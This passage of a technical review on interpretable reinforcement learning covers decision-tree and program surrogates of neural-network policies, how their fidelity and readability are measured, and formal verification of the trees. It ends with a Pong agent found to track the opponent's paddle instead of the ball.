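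A reader can understand this program quickly, but much of the credit belongs to the person who wrote the sketch. Without it, the search found no program that could complete a lap within 12 hours. It also failed when the researchers left out the extra states. The finished programs were slower than the network on both training tracks:

| Track | Network, seconds per lap | Program, seconds per lap |
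|---|---|---|
| CG-Speedway-1 | 54.27 | 61.56 |
| Aalborg | 109.66 | 158.87 |

Verma and colleagues then tested the network and the programs on four tracks that neither had trained on. The network crashed on all of them, while the programs finished every race. The programs also steered more smoothly. But because the programs didn't crash, they can't show why the network did. PIRL uses the network mainly to guide its search for a program that earns a high reward.

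### Following one path or reading the whole tree

Simulatability is how easily a person can work out by hand what a model will do, and it can refer to a single action or to the entire model. In the Pong example with 100 heights, the ordinary tree has 198 tests. If it is well balanced, each test rules out about half of the remaining leaves, so any single decision takes at most eight tests. VIPER's tree for a perfect score in the real game had 384 tests, but no path was longer than 16. A person can follow one path to find out why the paddle moved, but has to read all 384 tests to learn what the policy does in general.

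Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, measured both kinds of simulatability without human readers. They used the time a computer takes to calculate one action as a stand-in for the effort of following a single decision, and the program's size in bytes for the effort of reading the whole program.

Computing time depends heavily on the software. In the 2024 evaluation of INTERPRETER, trees with 64 tests took 236 microseconds per action in a standard software library but 79 as plain Python code. The 2025 study therefore rewrote every policy as plain Python, with each operation written out and run in sequence. Without this step, policies of the same form had almost the same measurements even when their sizes differed greatly.

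### Forty thousand surrogates

The researchers fitted about 40,000 surrogates to existing neural-network policies: 35,000 for eight classic control tasks, 5,000 for four simulated robots and 400 for four Atari games. The surrogates were linear formulas, ordinary trees, oblique trees and small neural networks. The trees had between 4 and 128 nodes.

They also compared three ways of fitting the surrogates. DAgger gave higher returns than behaviour cloning on the classic tasks and the robots. On Atari games, where they tested only DAgger and Q-DAgger, Q-DAgger did better. They didn't use Q-DAgger on the robots because it needs a fixed list of actions.

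The Atari result rests on only five repetitions per method, and the 2024 study by Kohler and colleagues found no such advantage. On the original version of Pong, trees of the same size scored about the same on average with either method, whereas Bastani and colleagues had needed a tree ten times as large with DAgger. The 2024 study suggests that the difference may have arisen because the Q-values were inaccurate, because oblique tests made the weighting less important, or because the researchers limited the number of leaves and not the depth.

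The surrogates almost always matched the original policies on the classic tasks, but on average they fell short on the robots and Atari games. Some fairly simple surrogates reached the target scores for Pong (20 features) and half-cheetah (17), but none did for Seaquest, which has 180 features in this version. Kohler and colleagues tested which properties of a task best predicted how simple a good surrogate could be. The number of features mattered most, with 81 per cent of the predictive importance for computing time and 36 per cent for program size.

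No form was best on every task. Small neural networks tended to score highest on the classic tasks, and trees on Atari games. A small network gave the best balance between score and simplicity in Lunar Lander, and a tree did in Pong. The ranking also depended on the measure. Trees took less time per action than networks, but a network could be shorter to write out than a tree with a similar number of parameters.

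The researchers support their measures by citing earlier user studies in which people found trees easier to understand than equations. They also found that the time an automatic checker needed to prove facts about a small network grew exponentially as the network became less simple by either measure. Neither result shows how well the measures predict a reader's effort on these policies. For example, a computer subtracts days from nitrogen as fast as it subtracts one height from another, though only the difference in heights means anything to a person.

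### Cutting a tree down

An engineer can fit a large tree and then remove parts of it, rather than fitting a small one from the start. *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* started with trees of up to 1,024 leaves and recorded the reward as they shrank. If both branches below a test lead to the same action, removing the test never changes what the tree does, so the reward stays the same.

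To shrink the tree further, the study's most successful method counts how often the tree uses each node and removes the least-used ones in batches. A rarely used branch may still prevent a crash, so the method runs the tree again after each batch. If the reward has fallen too far, it restores the batch, splits it in half and tries removing each half separately.

Across most tasks, the reward fell gradually as the tree shrank and then dropped sharply. For Cart Pole, cutting the tree from eight leaves to six had no effect on performance. In Acrobot, where the agent swings up a two-part pendulum, some smaller trees even did better than the full one. The results for Lunar Lander with continuous thrust were more erratic:

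| Leaves | Average reward | Share of the original policy's reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 236.5 | 89.8% |
| 654 | 219.0 | 83.2% |
| 126 | 163.5 | 62.1% |
| 116 | 137.9 | 52.4% |
| 32 | 206.4 | 78.4% |
| 29 | 185.3 | 70.4% |

The tree with 32 leaves scored much higher than the one with 116, so an engineer who stopped at the first big drop would have missed it. But each tree's scores varied widely, with standard deviations between 91 and 164 points. Picking the best of many noisy results tends to exaggerate how good the chosen tree is, so that tree needs a fresh test.

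After each cut, the method checks the reward but not whether the tree still agrees with the original policy, so the final tree may describe that policy poorly. The study measured readability by the number of leaves and didn't test the trees on people. It acknowledges that a larger tree with clear features may be easier to read than a smaller one.

### Features without names

The Atari trees in *ReShap* use features that nobody can interpret. A neural network compresses the game's images into 16 numbers, labelled F1 to F16, and the trees test these numbers. One path in the Ms. Pac-Man tree leads to action 7 if F13 is above 0.81, F7 is at most 1.97 and F11 is at most 20.08. Anyone can follow this path, but it doesn't show whether the agent is chasing a pill or fleeing a ghost.

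Putting the path into words doesn't help. The researchers gave such paths to a language model and asked for an explanation in terms of the game, but in the published example the model answered that the agent chose action 7 because F13 was above its threshold and the other two features were below theirs.

The Lunar Lander tree in the same work is much clearer, because its features are physical quantities. On one path, the tree fires the main engine if the craft is falling faster than a certain speed and its rate of rotation is below a threshold. This tree kept only 82 per cent of a PPO policy's return and 46 per cent of a DQN policy's, whereas the unreadable Ms. Pac-Man trees matched the returns of both kinds of policy almost exactly. For both games, the returns come from the full trees, but the paper shows the trees only to a depth of three tests.

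The researchers showed the Ms. Pac-Man tree to 50 people and asked them to work out its action in four states. They recorded answers, response times and a trust rating from 1 to 5, but the text gives no overall accuracy, average time or average rating. No comparison group saw a different explanation. The questions also don't seem to fit the printed tree. They give values for features 2, 4 and 12, most of them in the thousands, whereas the tree's first test is on feature 13 with a threshold of 0.81. Even a perfect score would show only that people can compare numbers with thresholds, not that they understand how the agent plays.

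INTERPRETER avoids unnamed features by using OCAtari, a program that reads the positions of objects from the game's memory. Its trees can then test the height of the ball or the distance to an enemy. This works only if the list of objects is complete. In Seaquest, a tree can't show that the agent reacts to its oxygen supply if the oxygen level isn't on the list. In Ms. Pac-Man, object detectors may treat the walls as background, although a player needs to know where they are to get through the maze. A robot with a camera has no game memory to read, so it would need an object detector, which can also make mistakes.

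Kohler and colleagues asked 19 machine-learning practitioners to rate Pong policies produced by INTERPRETER and three other methods. The practitioners rated INTERPRETER highest for showing which features matter, how the policy uses them, and whether it acts for the right reasons. The study recorded specialists' opinions and did not test what they could predict, and Towers and colleagues found that people's ratings were a poor guide to how much they had understood.

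### Turning a tree into sentences

Where the features have names, a language model can put a tree's tests into ordinary sentences. *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* describes a system that fits a tree to a policy and finds the path for the current state. The system then gives a language model the tests on that path, a description of the task, and some example explanations.

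The researchers tested the system on two simulated robots that search 20 rooms for disaster victims. They wrote the robots' policies by hand so that they would know the correct explanation for every action. Under one policy, the robots explore every room before they clear rubble or treat anyone. The table shows how often GPT-4's explanations of this policy were right, depending on whether it saw the tree path or a sample of recorded states and actions. Each figure comes from 20 explanations that an expert checked by hand:

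| Situation | Strategy right, tree path | Strategy right, recorded steps | Exact goal right, tree path | Exact goal right, recorded steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal several steps away | 90% | 40% | 25% | 5% |
| Goal reached on the next step | 100% | 70% | 70% | 95% |
| Action fits two strategies | 90% | 0% | 35% | 0% |

The tree path helped most when an action could fit either of two strategies. Without it, GPT-4 tended to answer as if the robots would help victims as soon as they found them. But even with the path, GPT-4 usually named the wrong room when the goal was several steps away.

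The path also contains only the tests behind the current action, so it is of little help in predicting the next one. Under another policy, the robots cleared rubble and treated victims as soon as they found them. When a robot was about to reach its goal, GPT-4 predicted its next action correctly in 40 per cent of cases when given the tree path and 75 per cent when given recorded steps.

In a study with 29 participants, people predicted the agent's next action better with written explanations based on the tree path than with explanations based on recorded steps, a plain list of the tests or no explanation. The odds of a correct prediction were between 4 and 18 times as high, depending on the comparison. The researchers found no significant difference between the tree-path explanations and those written by a human expert.

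Participants could not reliably spot false statements, however. The parts they marked as wrong had no significant connection with the actual errors. They also liked the explanations based on recorded steps about as much as those based on the tree path, although the recorded steps led to worse predictions. Using the tree path reduced false statements but didn't eliminate them, so a program or an expert would have to check the text against the tree.

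Text that describes the tree perfectly can still be wrong about the policy, because the tree only approximates it. The accuracy figures provide little evidence about this risk, because a tree can easily reproduce simple policies that a person wrote as rules but may fit a trained neural network less well.

The same approach might extend to policies that are language models. ORCAID, INTERPRETER and the trees in *ReShap* all imitate controllers or game players. *ReShap* proposes language models trained by reinforcement learning as future work, with the user's prompt as the state and each token (a word or part of a word) as an action. A global surrogate would need readable features for any text and would have to choose among many thousands of tokens. A single token, like one of a robot's tiny movements, also explains little, so a readable surrogate would probably have to treat a larger step,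 such as using a software tool, as one action.

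## How faithful a surrogate is, and over which states

However readable a surrogate is, it explains the original policy only where the two behave alike. Researchers use three measures to test this:

| Measure | How to calculate it |
|---|---|
| Action agreement | The share of tested states in which both choose the same action |
| Value lost | The average of V(s) − Q(s, a), where a is the surrogate's action and both values belong to the original policy |
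| Return | The total reward the surrogate earns when it acts alone |

Suppose the racing car drives for 200 steps, and the original policy swerves on 10 of them to avoid obstacles. As before, swerving near an obstacle is worth 9, braking 8.8 and driving straight on −1. On an empty road, the best and worst actions differ by only 0.1. Three invented trees get these scores in the states that the original policy visits:

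| Tree | Steps with a different action | Action agreement | Value lost per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight-on tree (never swerves) | 10 near obstacles | 95% | 0.5 |
| Swerving tree (swerves when the policy does) | 10 on empty road | 95% | at most 0.005 |
| Braking tree (brakes instead of swerving) | 10 near obstacles, 50 on empty road | 70% | at most 0.035 |

The straight-on tree, which needs only one leaf, reaches 95 per cent agreement because the car rarely swerves, but it would crash at the first obstacle. Researchers can detect this failure by reporting agreement for each action separately, or by comparing the score with that of always choosing the most common action. The braking tree disagrees much more often but would lose little reward. Although it controls the car decently, it explains the policy badly, because a reader would conclude that the car brakes for obstacles rather than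 swerves around them.

A surrogate that agrees with the policy on 95 per cent of steps still disagrees with it about 10 times, on average, in a 200-step episode. If disagreements were independent, only about 1 episode in 28,500 would have none (0.95²⁰⁰). For half of episodes to have none, agreement would have to be 99.65 per cent. Real disagreements tend to cluster, so a tree could also average 95 per cent by matching the policy throughout 19 episodes and getting every step of the twentieth wrong.

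### When a surrogate beats the original policy

In experiments, some surrogates that usually chose the same action as the original policy played poorly, while others played well despite low agreement with it. *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* extends an earlier method, SILVER, to games with many actions. The extended method calculates how much each feature contributes to the policy's choice in each state and sorts the states into as many clusters as there are actions. It then picks one state near the border between each pair of clusters, records the original policy's action there, and fits a surrogate to those actions.

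The surrogates learned from only one borderline state per pair of actions, which gives 36 states in Ms. Pac-Man, with its nine actions, and 153 in RoadRunner, with its 18. In Ms. Pac-Man, a logistic regression agreed with a PPO policy in 82.9 per cent of states but played much worse. In RoadRunner, a decision tree agreed with a DQN policy in only 54.7 per cent of states but scored slightly higher than the policy. *ReShap*, which has the same first author, fits surrogates to all visited states instead, and its Lunar Lander results show the same mismatch between agreement and performance. A tree with 78 per cent agreement got less than half of a DQN policy's return, while a logistic regression with 73 per cent got almost twice the policy's return.

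*ReShap* treats return as the main measure and agreement as a secondary check. That makes sense for choosing a controller, but a surrogate that beats the original policy may do so by leaving out the behaviour that needs explaining. Suppose the racing car's network wrongly brakes at shadows. A small tree may be too simple to reproduce this braking, so it drives faster than the network. An engineer then can't use the tree to find out why the car keeps braking on an empty road.

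Equal returns are also weak evidence that a surrogate is faithful. Al-Tamari and Kadour (2026), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation*, fitted a tree to a network that balances a pole on a cart. Both earned the maximum of 1,000 points per episode, and the tree never failed in 50 test episodes. But the network held the pole almost upright with smooth forces, while the tree kept reversing the force, so the pole swung between two angles. (The researchers report swings of about 0.5 radians either way and a failure limit of 0.209, which cannot both be right if the tree never failed.) Someone reading the tree would learn a way to balance a pole but get the wrong idea of how the network does it.

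### Adding fidelity to the objective

Liu, Chen and Tan (2023), in *Fidelity-Induced Interpretable Policy Extraction for Reinforcement Learning*, tried to correct this by rewarding surrogates for fidelity. Their method, FIPE, scores a surrogate by:

U − η (π(a|s) − π̂(a|s))²

Here U is the return, and π(a|s) and π̂(a|s) are the probabilities that the original policy and the surrogate assign to action a in state s. The engineer chooses η, which sets how much fidelity counts. FIPE repeatedly collects data by running a mixture of the two policies, fits a new surrogate, and keeps it if it scores better than the old one.

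The researchers argue that methods such as VIPER favour reward over fidelity. VIPER's loss does count every disagreement, but a disagreement in a state with a low weight adds almost nothing. They compared the methods in StarCraft II battles between teams of three or eight units:

| Surrogate | Agreement, 3 units | Battles won, 3 units | Agreement, 8 units | Battles won, 8 units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
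| DAgger, tree | 71.7% | 77.2% | 76.7% | 22.8% |
| VIPER, tree | 66.0% | 77.8% | 76.5% | 0.7% |
| FIPE, tree | 89.3% | 87.7% | 79.1% | 24.0% |
| FIPE, nearest neighbours | 92.3% | 94.4% | 77.4% | 64.3% |
| FIPE, support vector machine | 90.3% | 86.2% | 76.9% | 78.8% |

In the small battle, FIPE's tree agreed with the original policy much more often than the other two trees and also won more. In the large battle, all five surrogates agreed with the policy almost equally often, but their win rates ranged from 0.7 to 78.8 per cent. The two that won most, a nearest-neighbour model and a support vector machine, are hard to read. The nearest-neighbour model copies the action from similar recorded states, and the support vector machine separates the actions with a boundary calculated from many recorded states.

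Liu and colleagues argue that the fidelity term doesn't reduce the return, because it shrinks to zero as the number of samples grows. The term can only shrink to zero if the surrogate can represent the original policy. A small tree usually can't, so the engineer still has to decide how much reward to give up for fidelity.

Later studies have reported both how closely a surrogate matches the policy's actions and how much reward it keeps. For robots controlled by continuous forces, exact agreement is almost impossible, so Lopez-Miguel and colleagues measured the average squared difference between the surrogate's action and the policy's in test states. The two measures largely agreed here. ORCAID and Cubist, another rule-learning program, generally had the smallest errors and kept the most reward.

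### Fidelity depends on the states tested

Engineers know a tree's fidelity only for the kinds of states they have tested, which can be a small part of the state space. Liu (2026), in *Auditability Is Not One Property*, trained eight policies on Acrobot, the two-part pendulum, and divided the range of each of its six features into four, giving a grid of 4,096 cells. Rules drawn from all eight policies' recorded play covered 608 cells, and those from a single policy covered about a third of these, or 5 per cent of the grid. Many of the other cells may be physically impossible. Liu's rules assign no action to uncovered cells, whereas a tree fitted to the same play would assign one to every cell.

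The number of tested states also matters. If a tree agrees with the policy in all of 1,000 independently drawn states, its true rate of disagreement could still be as high as 0.3 per cent (with 95 per cent confidence), or about one step in 333. Successive states in an episode resemble each other, so 1,000 steps from a few episodes provide even less assurance.

Test states can come from three kinds of run:

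| Who is in control | What agreement shows | What the test misses |
|---|---|---|
| The original policy | How well the tree describes normal behaviour | Situations that the policy normally avoids |
| The tree | Whether the tree still matches the policy after its own mistakes | Situations that only the original policy reaches |
| The original policy, with random disturbances | How well the tree describes recovery from mishaps | Anything beyond the reach of the disturbances |

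Suppose a tree agrees with the car's policy in 98 per cent of states on the usual route and 60 per cent of states off it. A test on the policy's own driving, which stays on the route, gives 98 per cent. If the tree drives instead and spends 30 per cent of its time off the route, a test on that drive gives 0.7 × 98 + 0.3 × 60 = 86.6 per cent. The 98 per cent figure applies to explanations of what the policy does on a normal drive, but agreement is likely to be only 60 per cent when explaining what it did after skidding off the route.

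The choice of states may also explain FIPE's results in the large battle. The researchers' formula averages agreement over states that the original policy visits, but a surrogate that makes a few early mistakes soon ends up losing the battle, in states that the original policy would rarely visit.

Al-Tamari and Kadour trained their tree on disturbed runs. They added random noise to the network's forces, which brought the pole close to falling, and recorded how the network recovered. Unlike DAgger, this method never puts a poor tree in control. Engineers could hold back some of the disturbed runs from training and use them to test the tree. The size of the noise limits what such a test covers, since runs with small pushes don't include the policy's response to large ones.

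Even perfect agreement in every state of a task may not extend beyond that task. Gross, Betten and Spieker (2025), in *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, calculated an optimal policy for a taxi that has to complete five jobs without running out of fuel. They then trained 100 networks to imitate it, using the same data but different random starting weights. A model checker followed every possible course of events and found that 82 of the networks behaved identically and always completed the five jobs. The researchers then gave five of these networks longer tasks. The table shows their chances of completing every job:

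| Network | 5 jobs | 6 jobs | 7 jobs | 8 jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 23% |
| 3 | 100% | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| 4 | 100% | 87.5% | 17.6% | 0% |
| 5 | 100% | 100% | 94% | 0% |

Watching these networks complete five jobs could not have revealed the differences. Although the networks were not readable surrogates, a surrogate tree can diverge from the original policy in the same way when the task changes.

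### Trees for one starting point

Another approach is to cover fewer states and be explicit about the limits. *Interpretable Local Tree Surrogate Policies* (Mern, Krishnan and colleagues, 2022) builds a tree that describes only what could happen from the current state onwards. Its nodes are actions instead of tests on features. The root is the action the policy takes now, and each branch leads to an action the policy may take next. The tree also gives the probability of reaching each action and the expected reward.

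The program starts with many copies of the current state, simulates one step from each and groups the results by the action the policy would take next. The user sets the maximum number of branches, the maximum depth and the largest acceptable loss in Q-value, so the fidelity target limits lost value rather than disagreements with the policy.

In an invented example with 1,000 copies, the car's policy would next drive straight on in 700, swerve in 250 and brake in 50. With a single branch, every copy drives straight on. If the loss is 0.4 for each copy that should swerve and 0.2 for each that should brake, the total is 100 + 10 = 110. The program then tries two branches, one for driving straight on and one for swerving. The 50 copies that should brake join the swerving branch, where they lose 0.1 each, so the total falls to 5. If the user accepts a loss of up to 20, the program stops there.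 The finished tree shows a 30 per cent chance of swerving, although the policy would swerve in 25 per cent of cases and brake in 5 per cent.

The tree can also restrict the agent. At each step, the original policy chooses only from the actions that the tree shows as possible. The agent then cannot do anything the user hasn't seen, at least until it reaches the end of a branch and the program builds a new tree.

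This restriction reduced reward only slightly in the experiments. In a simulation of vaccine distribution between cities, the average score fell by 1.6 per cent, from −149.8 to −152.2. A local linear surrogate fitted with LIME, a widely used explanation method, scored 23 per cent below the original policy. The comparison gives the tree an advantage, because the original policy still chooses among the tree's actions. The vaccine tree also showed that the policy gives priority to cities with many people still to infect, where a vaccine has time to work, rather than to the most heavily infected cities.

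In a grid world with random movement, the restricted agent lost 4.4 per cent of its reward when the trees could be ten steps deep and 1.3 per cent when they could be three. But the original policy took over without restrictions at the end of each branch, so shallow trees had fewer steps in which to reduce the reward. The smaller loss therefore doesn't show that they were more faithful.

### Different samples, different trees

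Two trees can match a policy about equally well and still give different explanations. Suppose the distance to an obstacle and the time until the car reaches it predict swerving almost equally well. CART splits first on whichever does slightly better in its sample. With another recording of the same policy, it may choose the other one, and the tests further down the tree then apply to different groups of states.

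Bastani, Kim and Bastani (2017), in *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction*, measured this kind of instability. Their method estimates how the input data are distributed, then draws new inputs for every test in the tree and asks the original model to label them. They fitted ten trees to the same model and counted how often two trees had the same feature and threshold at the same position:

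| Inputs drawn for each test | Their method | Older sampling method |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 52% | 22% |
| 20,000 | 67% | 25% |

With the older method, it is hard to generate enough inputs for tests deep in the tree. Bastani and colleagues prove that their trees converge to a single tree as the number of samples grows, if no two tests are exactly tied. But even with 20,000 inputs per test, a third of the positions differed. The original model predicted diabetes risk from patient records, so the percentages may not apply to trees fitted to policies. Counting only exact matches is also strict, because tests at 30 and 30.1 metres would count as different.

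Recent experiments with policies have measured related problems. Gross and colleagues ranked the features by how strongly they affected each of the 82 identically behaving networks, and the rankings differed. Fuel came second in some networks and behind one of the taxi's coordinates in others. Liu found the reverse, that policies with similar rules can behave differently. Pairs of separately trained policies shared, on average, 56 per cent of all the rules that either had, yet they chose the same action in only 51.4 per cent of new states, which Liu could not distinguish from chance. This is possibly because the cells were coarse, so two policies could match on a cell's rule and still act differently within the cell. Liu compared different policies, not several surrogates of one policy, but the result is a reason not to judge fidelity by how similar two sets of rules look.

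An engineer can check a tree's stability by fitting several trees to separate recordings. Tests that appear in most of the trees are less likely to be artifacts of a particular sample. States in which the trees choose different actions are also worth checking directly against the original policy.

### Rudin's objection

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues against using surrogates to explain models that make decisions with serious consequences. A perfect surrogate would make the original model unnecessary, while one that matches it 90 per cent of the time gives wrong explanations the other 10 per cent. A user who can't tell which explanations are wrong can't trust any of them, or the original model.

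Rudin also argues that a surrogate may agree almost perfectly with the original model yet rely on completely different features. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a commercial program that US courts use to predict whether a person will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS's predictions, found that race mattered in that model and accused COMPAS of depending on race. But race is correlated with age and criminal history, and COMPAS may not depend on race beyond those correlations. Rudin suggests calling such models "summaries of predictions" or "trends" instead of explanations.

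The argument about the unknown tenth is weaker when engineers can run the policy, because they can put any recorded state into both the policy and the tree and withhold the tree's explanation if the actions differ. This check doesn't work for general questions about future behaviour, since nobody knows in advance which states will occur.

The argument about features is harder to answer, because checking actions doesn't show what caused them. On a track where all the obstacles are at bends, a tree may test for bends while the network responds to obstacles, and the two will agree on every lap. Engineers would have to test states where the features vary separately, such as an obstacle on a straight. Results from Gross and colleagues suggest that policies do have this problem, because their networks behaved identically but the same features differed in importance between them.

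Rudin recommends using a readable model from the start and disputes the common belief that this must reduce accuracy. For example, a model with three rules, based only on age and the number of past crimes, predicts new arrests as accurately as COMPAS. Rudin makes the claim about accuracy mainly for data with meaningful features, where simple and complex models often perform about equally well.

One way to follow this advice in reinforcement learning is to fit a tree to a network and then let the tree make the decisions. The tree then describes the policy in use exactly, so its disagreements with the network no longer make it a less accurate explanation. They may still affect the machine being controlled. Al-Tamari and Kadour warn that rapid switching of forces, like their tree's, causes mechanical wear.

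### Trees trained by reinforcement learning

An engineer can also skip the network and train the tree directly to earn reward. This is hard because reinforcement learning usually improves a policy through many small adjustments, each based on how a slight change in a parameter would affect the result. A slight change in a tree's threshold usually has no effect, because each state still falls on the same side of it.

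Marton, Grams and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization*, present a solution called SYMPOL. The tree chooses actions using ordinary tests on single features, but SYMPOL calculates each training update as if those tests changed smoothly, so PPO can train the tree as it would a neural network. The critic, which estimates future reward during training, remains a neural network because nobody needs to read it afterwards.

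Training a tree this way can be unstable, because changing the top test sends many states down different paths. SYMPOL therefore collects more experience between updates as training goes on, ending with 128 times as many steps as at the start. The finished trees averaged about 50 nodes after the program removed redundant branches.

The researchers compared SYMPOL with trees fitted to a trained network by a simple form of DAgger. Those trees had about 60 nodes on average with a depth limit of five, and 292 with a limit of eight. The table shows average returns over 25 test episodes:

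| Task | SYMPOL | Fitted tree, depth 5 | Fitted tree, depth 8 | Network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart Pole | 500 | 446 | 476 | 500 |
| Acrobot | −80 | −97 | −75 | −72 |
| Lunar Lander | −57 | −197 | −150 | 241 |
| Mountain Car, continuous | 94 | 97 | 96 | 95 |
| Pendulum | −323 | −1,251 | −854 | −191 |

Marton and colleagues also measured how much return was lost between the model that learned the task and the model that people read. They used Cohen's d, which divides the difference between two averages by the spread of the results and counts as large above 0.8. The fitted trees scored 3.4 at depth five and 2.5 at depth eight, while SYMPOL scored −0.02. SYMPOL's score is close to zero by design, because the tree that learns is also the tree that people read. These scores compare only return, so they don't show how often the fitted trees chose the network's action.

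In a separate comparison, Marton and colleagues found that small trees fitted with VIPER performed about as well as their other fitted trees. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) repeats the results and reports that SYMPOL outperformed VIPER, but it is not an independent test because it presents SYMPOL as its own method.

Direct training removes the gap between explanation and policy, but it doesn't make a small tree as capable as a network. In Lunar Lander, SYMPOL's tree earned far less than the network. The 2026 pruning study allowed far larger trees and reached a much higher return on this task. SYMPOL did better in grid worlds, where many tests only check whether a certain object is in a certain place. In one where the agent must find the gap in a wall of lava, SYMPOL scored 0.953, compared with 0.760 for the network and 0.799 for the better of the fitted trees.

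In another grid world, the agent reached the goal every time, but its tree showed that it had learned only to follow the wall and avoid lava. It got stuck when the researchers moved the goal and the lava. They retrained it with both in random positions, and the new tree included tests for the goal and solved the changed grids. Because the tree was the policy, they could read the fault from it without first checking whether a surrogate had introduced it. Training a new tree on the same task would not reliably explain a network already in use, since the tree may solve the task differently.

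## Finding faults with each approach

The grid-world tree's fault was easy to spot because the tree was small enough to read. Nobody can check a tree with hundreds of tests by reading it, but a program can search for situations in which the tree fails.

### Turning a tree into constraints

Bastani and colleagues demonstrated such a search on a one-player toy version of Pong. A ball bounces off the top and sides of a screen 30 units wide and 20 high, while a paddle slides along the bottom. The game ends if the ball misses the paddle. Five numbers describe the state: the ball's two coordinates, its two speeds and the paddle's position. The paddle can move left, move right or stay still.

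A proof that the tree never loses only needs to show that a ball falling from the upper half of the screen always bounces back up. The ball never loses speed, so it then returns to the top and falls again, and the same argument applies. It moves at least one unit up or down per step, so 40 steps are more than enough for each fall. The proof therefore has to cover only 40 steps, but for infinitely many starting positions and speeds.

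A program writes the tree and the physics of the game as a list of constraints. Each leaf fixes the action for one region of states. As long as the ball doesn't bounce, the next state then follows from the current one by simple addition. Suppose a leaf has the action "left" for every state with the ball at x ≤ 12 and the paddle at p > 15, and the paddle moves one unit per step. The constraint is:

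If xₜ ≤ 12 and pₜ > 15, then xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + vₓ, yₜ₊₁ = yₜ + v_y and pₜ₊₁ = pₜ − 1

Here y is the ball's height, and vₓ and v_y are its speeds. Bounces have their own constraints, which reverse one of the speeds. The program repeats the whole list for each of the 40 steps and adds the conditions that the ball starts in the upper half, moving down, and never moves up again.

A solver called Z3 then looks for numbers that meet all the constraints at once. Any it finds describe a game that the tree loses, and if it proves that there are none, the tree cannot lose.

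### A losing case that 50 games missed

VIPER's tree for toy Pong had 31 nodes and earned the maximum score in all 50 test games, but its true loss rate could still be as high as about 6 per cent (with 95 per cent confidence). The solver found that the tree can lose when the ball starts near the edge of the screen, because the paddle moves back and forth and may miss it.

Bastani and colleagues found two repairs for this case. One was to add a test at the top of the tree that chooses a safer action in the region where the tree had failed. The other was to lengthen the paddle from eight units to nine. With either repair, the solver proved in about five seconds that the tree never loses.

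The fault and the proof apply only to the tree, not to the original network. The network did not lose in the case that the solver found, and the researchers acknowledge that they cannot know whether it loses in others. An engineer therefore has a guarantee only when the repaired tree itself plays, not when the tree is used to explain the network. The losing case is still a useful test, because the engineer can start a game from the same position with the network in control.

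A tree and a network can also share a fault. Bastani and colleagues fitted a tree to a network that balances a pole on a cart, and both earned perfect scores. But neither was stable. The pole was not guaranteed to settle upright, since the reward required only that it stay above a certain height. To get a stable tree, the researchers had to fit one to a different controller.

All these proofs need a model of the environment. Bastani and colleagues had none for the Atari version of Pong, so they checked only how much a state could change before the tree chose another action. For each of five states, this took under three seconds with VIPER's 769-node tree and 36 to 40 seconds with DAgger's much larger one. A tool for checking networks took 12 to 649 seconds for four of those states and had not finished the fifth after an hour.

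### Checking a team of drones

*Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* applies formal checking to a much larger problem. Five simulated drones move around a 20-by-20 grid, exchange messages and try to capture three targets within 200 steps. The trees fitted to their networks had about 1,800 leaves each, or 4,200 when the depth limit was raised. The smaller trees agreed with the networks in 97.9 per cent of 20,000 test states. When the trees used the drones' raw observations instead of hand-designed features, agreement fell to 78.2 per cent.

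The researchers translated the trees into a model for PRISM, a program that calculates how likely an event is. The drones start in random positions, and at each leaf the model sometimes replaces the tree's action with a random one, depending on how often the network disagreed with that leaf in test states.

Five drones together have too many possible states to check, so the researchers calculated the probability of a collision for each of the ten pairs and added them up. If the pair probabilities are right, the sum is at least as high as the true probability of a collision among the five. But the pair probabilities are estimates, because they rely on statistics from 1,000 recorded runs to describe how the other drones behave.

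The model met 16 of the 18 requirements, including all five for safety. The probability of a collision was 0.3 per cent, against a limit of 1 per cent. The two requirements it missed were for capturing all three targets (43.8 per cent, when 50 was required) and dividing up roles between the drones (68.8 per cent, when 75 was required).

These results describe the trees, and the paper proves only a weak limit for the networks:

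probability for the network ≤ probability for the tree + Hε

H is the number of steps in an episode, and ε is the rate of disagreement. With 200 steps and 2.1 per cent disagreement, Hε is 4.2. The limit is useless, as the researchers point out, because no probability can exceed 1. Proving a collision rate below 1 per cent this way would require more than 99.996 per cent agreement.

The researchers therefore also ran the networks in 10,000 simulated episodes:

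| Event | Model based on the trees | Networks in simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Collision | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| Drone crosses the boundary | 2.1% | 1.8% |
| Drones always keep their distance | 97.2% | 97.8% |
| At least one target captured | 97.8% | 98.4% |
| All three targets captured | 43.8% | 48.2% |
| Coordinated capture | 82.4% | 86.1% |

They describe this as empirical validation and say they verify an abstraction, not the networks directly. The simulation is good evidence that drones controlled by the networks rarely collide when they start from random positions. But that evidence doesn't depend on the fitted trees, and it doesn't cover other starting positions, such as drones crowded into one corner.

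The trees are more useful for showing auditors where to look. Of the states in which a tree and its network disagreed, 68 per cent were in crowded areas. But only 7 per cent had another drone within two cells, which may be why the collision figures matched so well. Because 1,800 leaves are too many to read, the researchers suggest that auditors extract the 8 to 15 nodes that lead to the leaves where collisions are likely.

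### The agent that watched the wrong paddle

Reading a few tests in a decision tree was enough to expose a fault in Pong agents that nobody had noticed. Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, trained agents on the positions of objects and the distances between them instead of on images, then used VIPER to fit a tree to each agent's network. In one state, the Pong tree chose its action by testing the vertical distance between the two paddles and largely ignored the ball.

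This works because the game moves the opponent's paddle to follow the ball, with a small delay. Delfosse and colleagues recorded 100,000 frames and found a correlation of 99.6 per cent between the heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle. The ball also flickers on the screen, so they suggest the paddle may be the more reliable guide.

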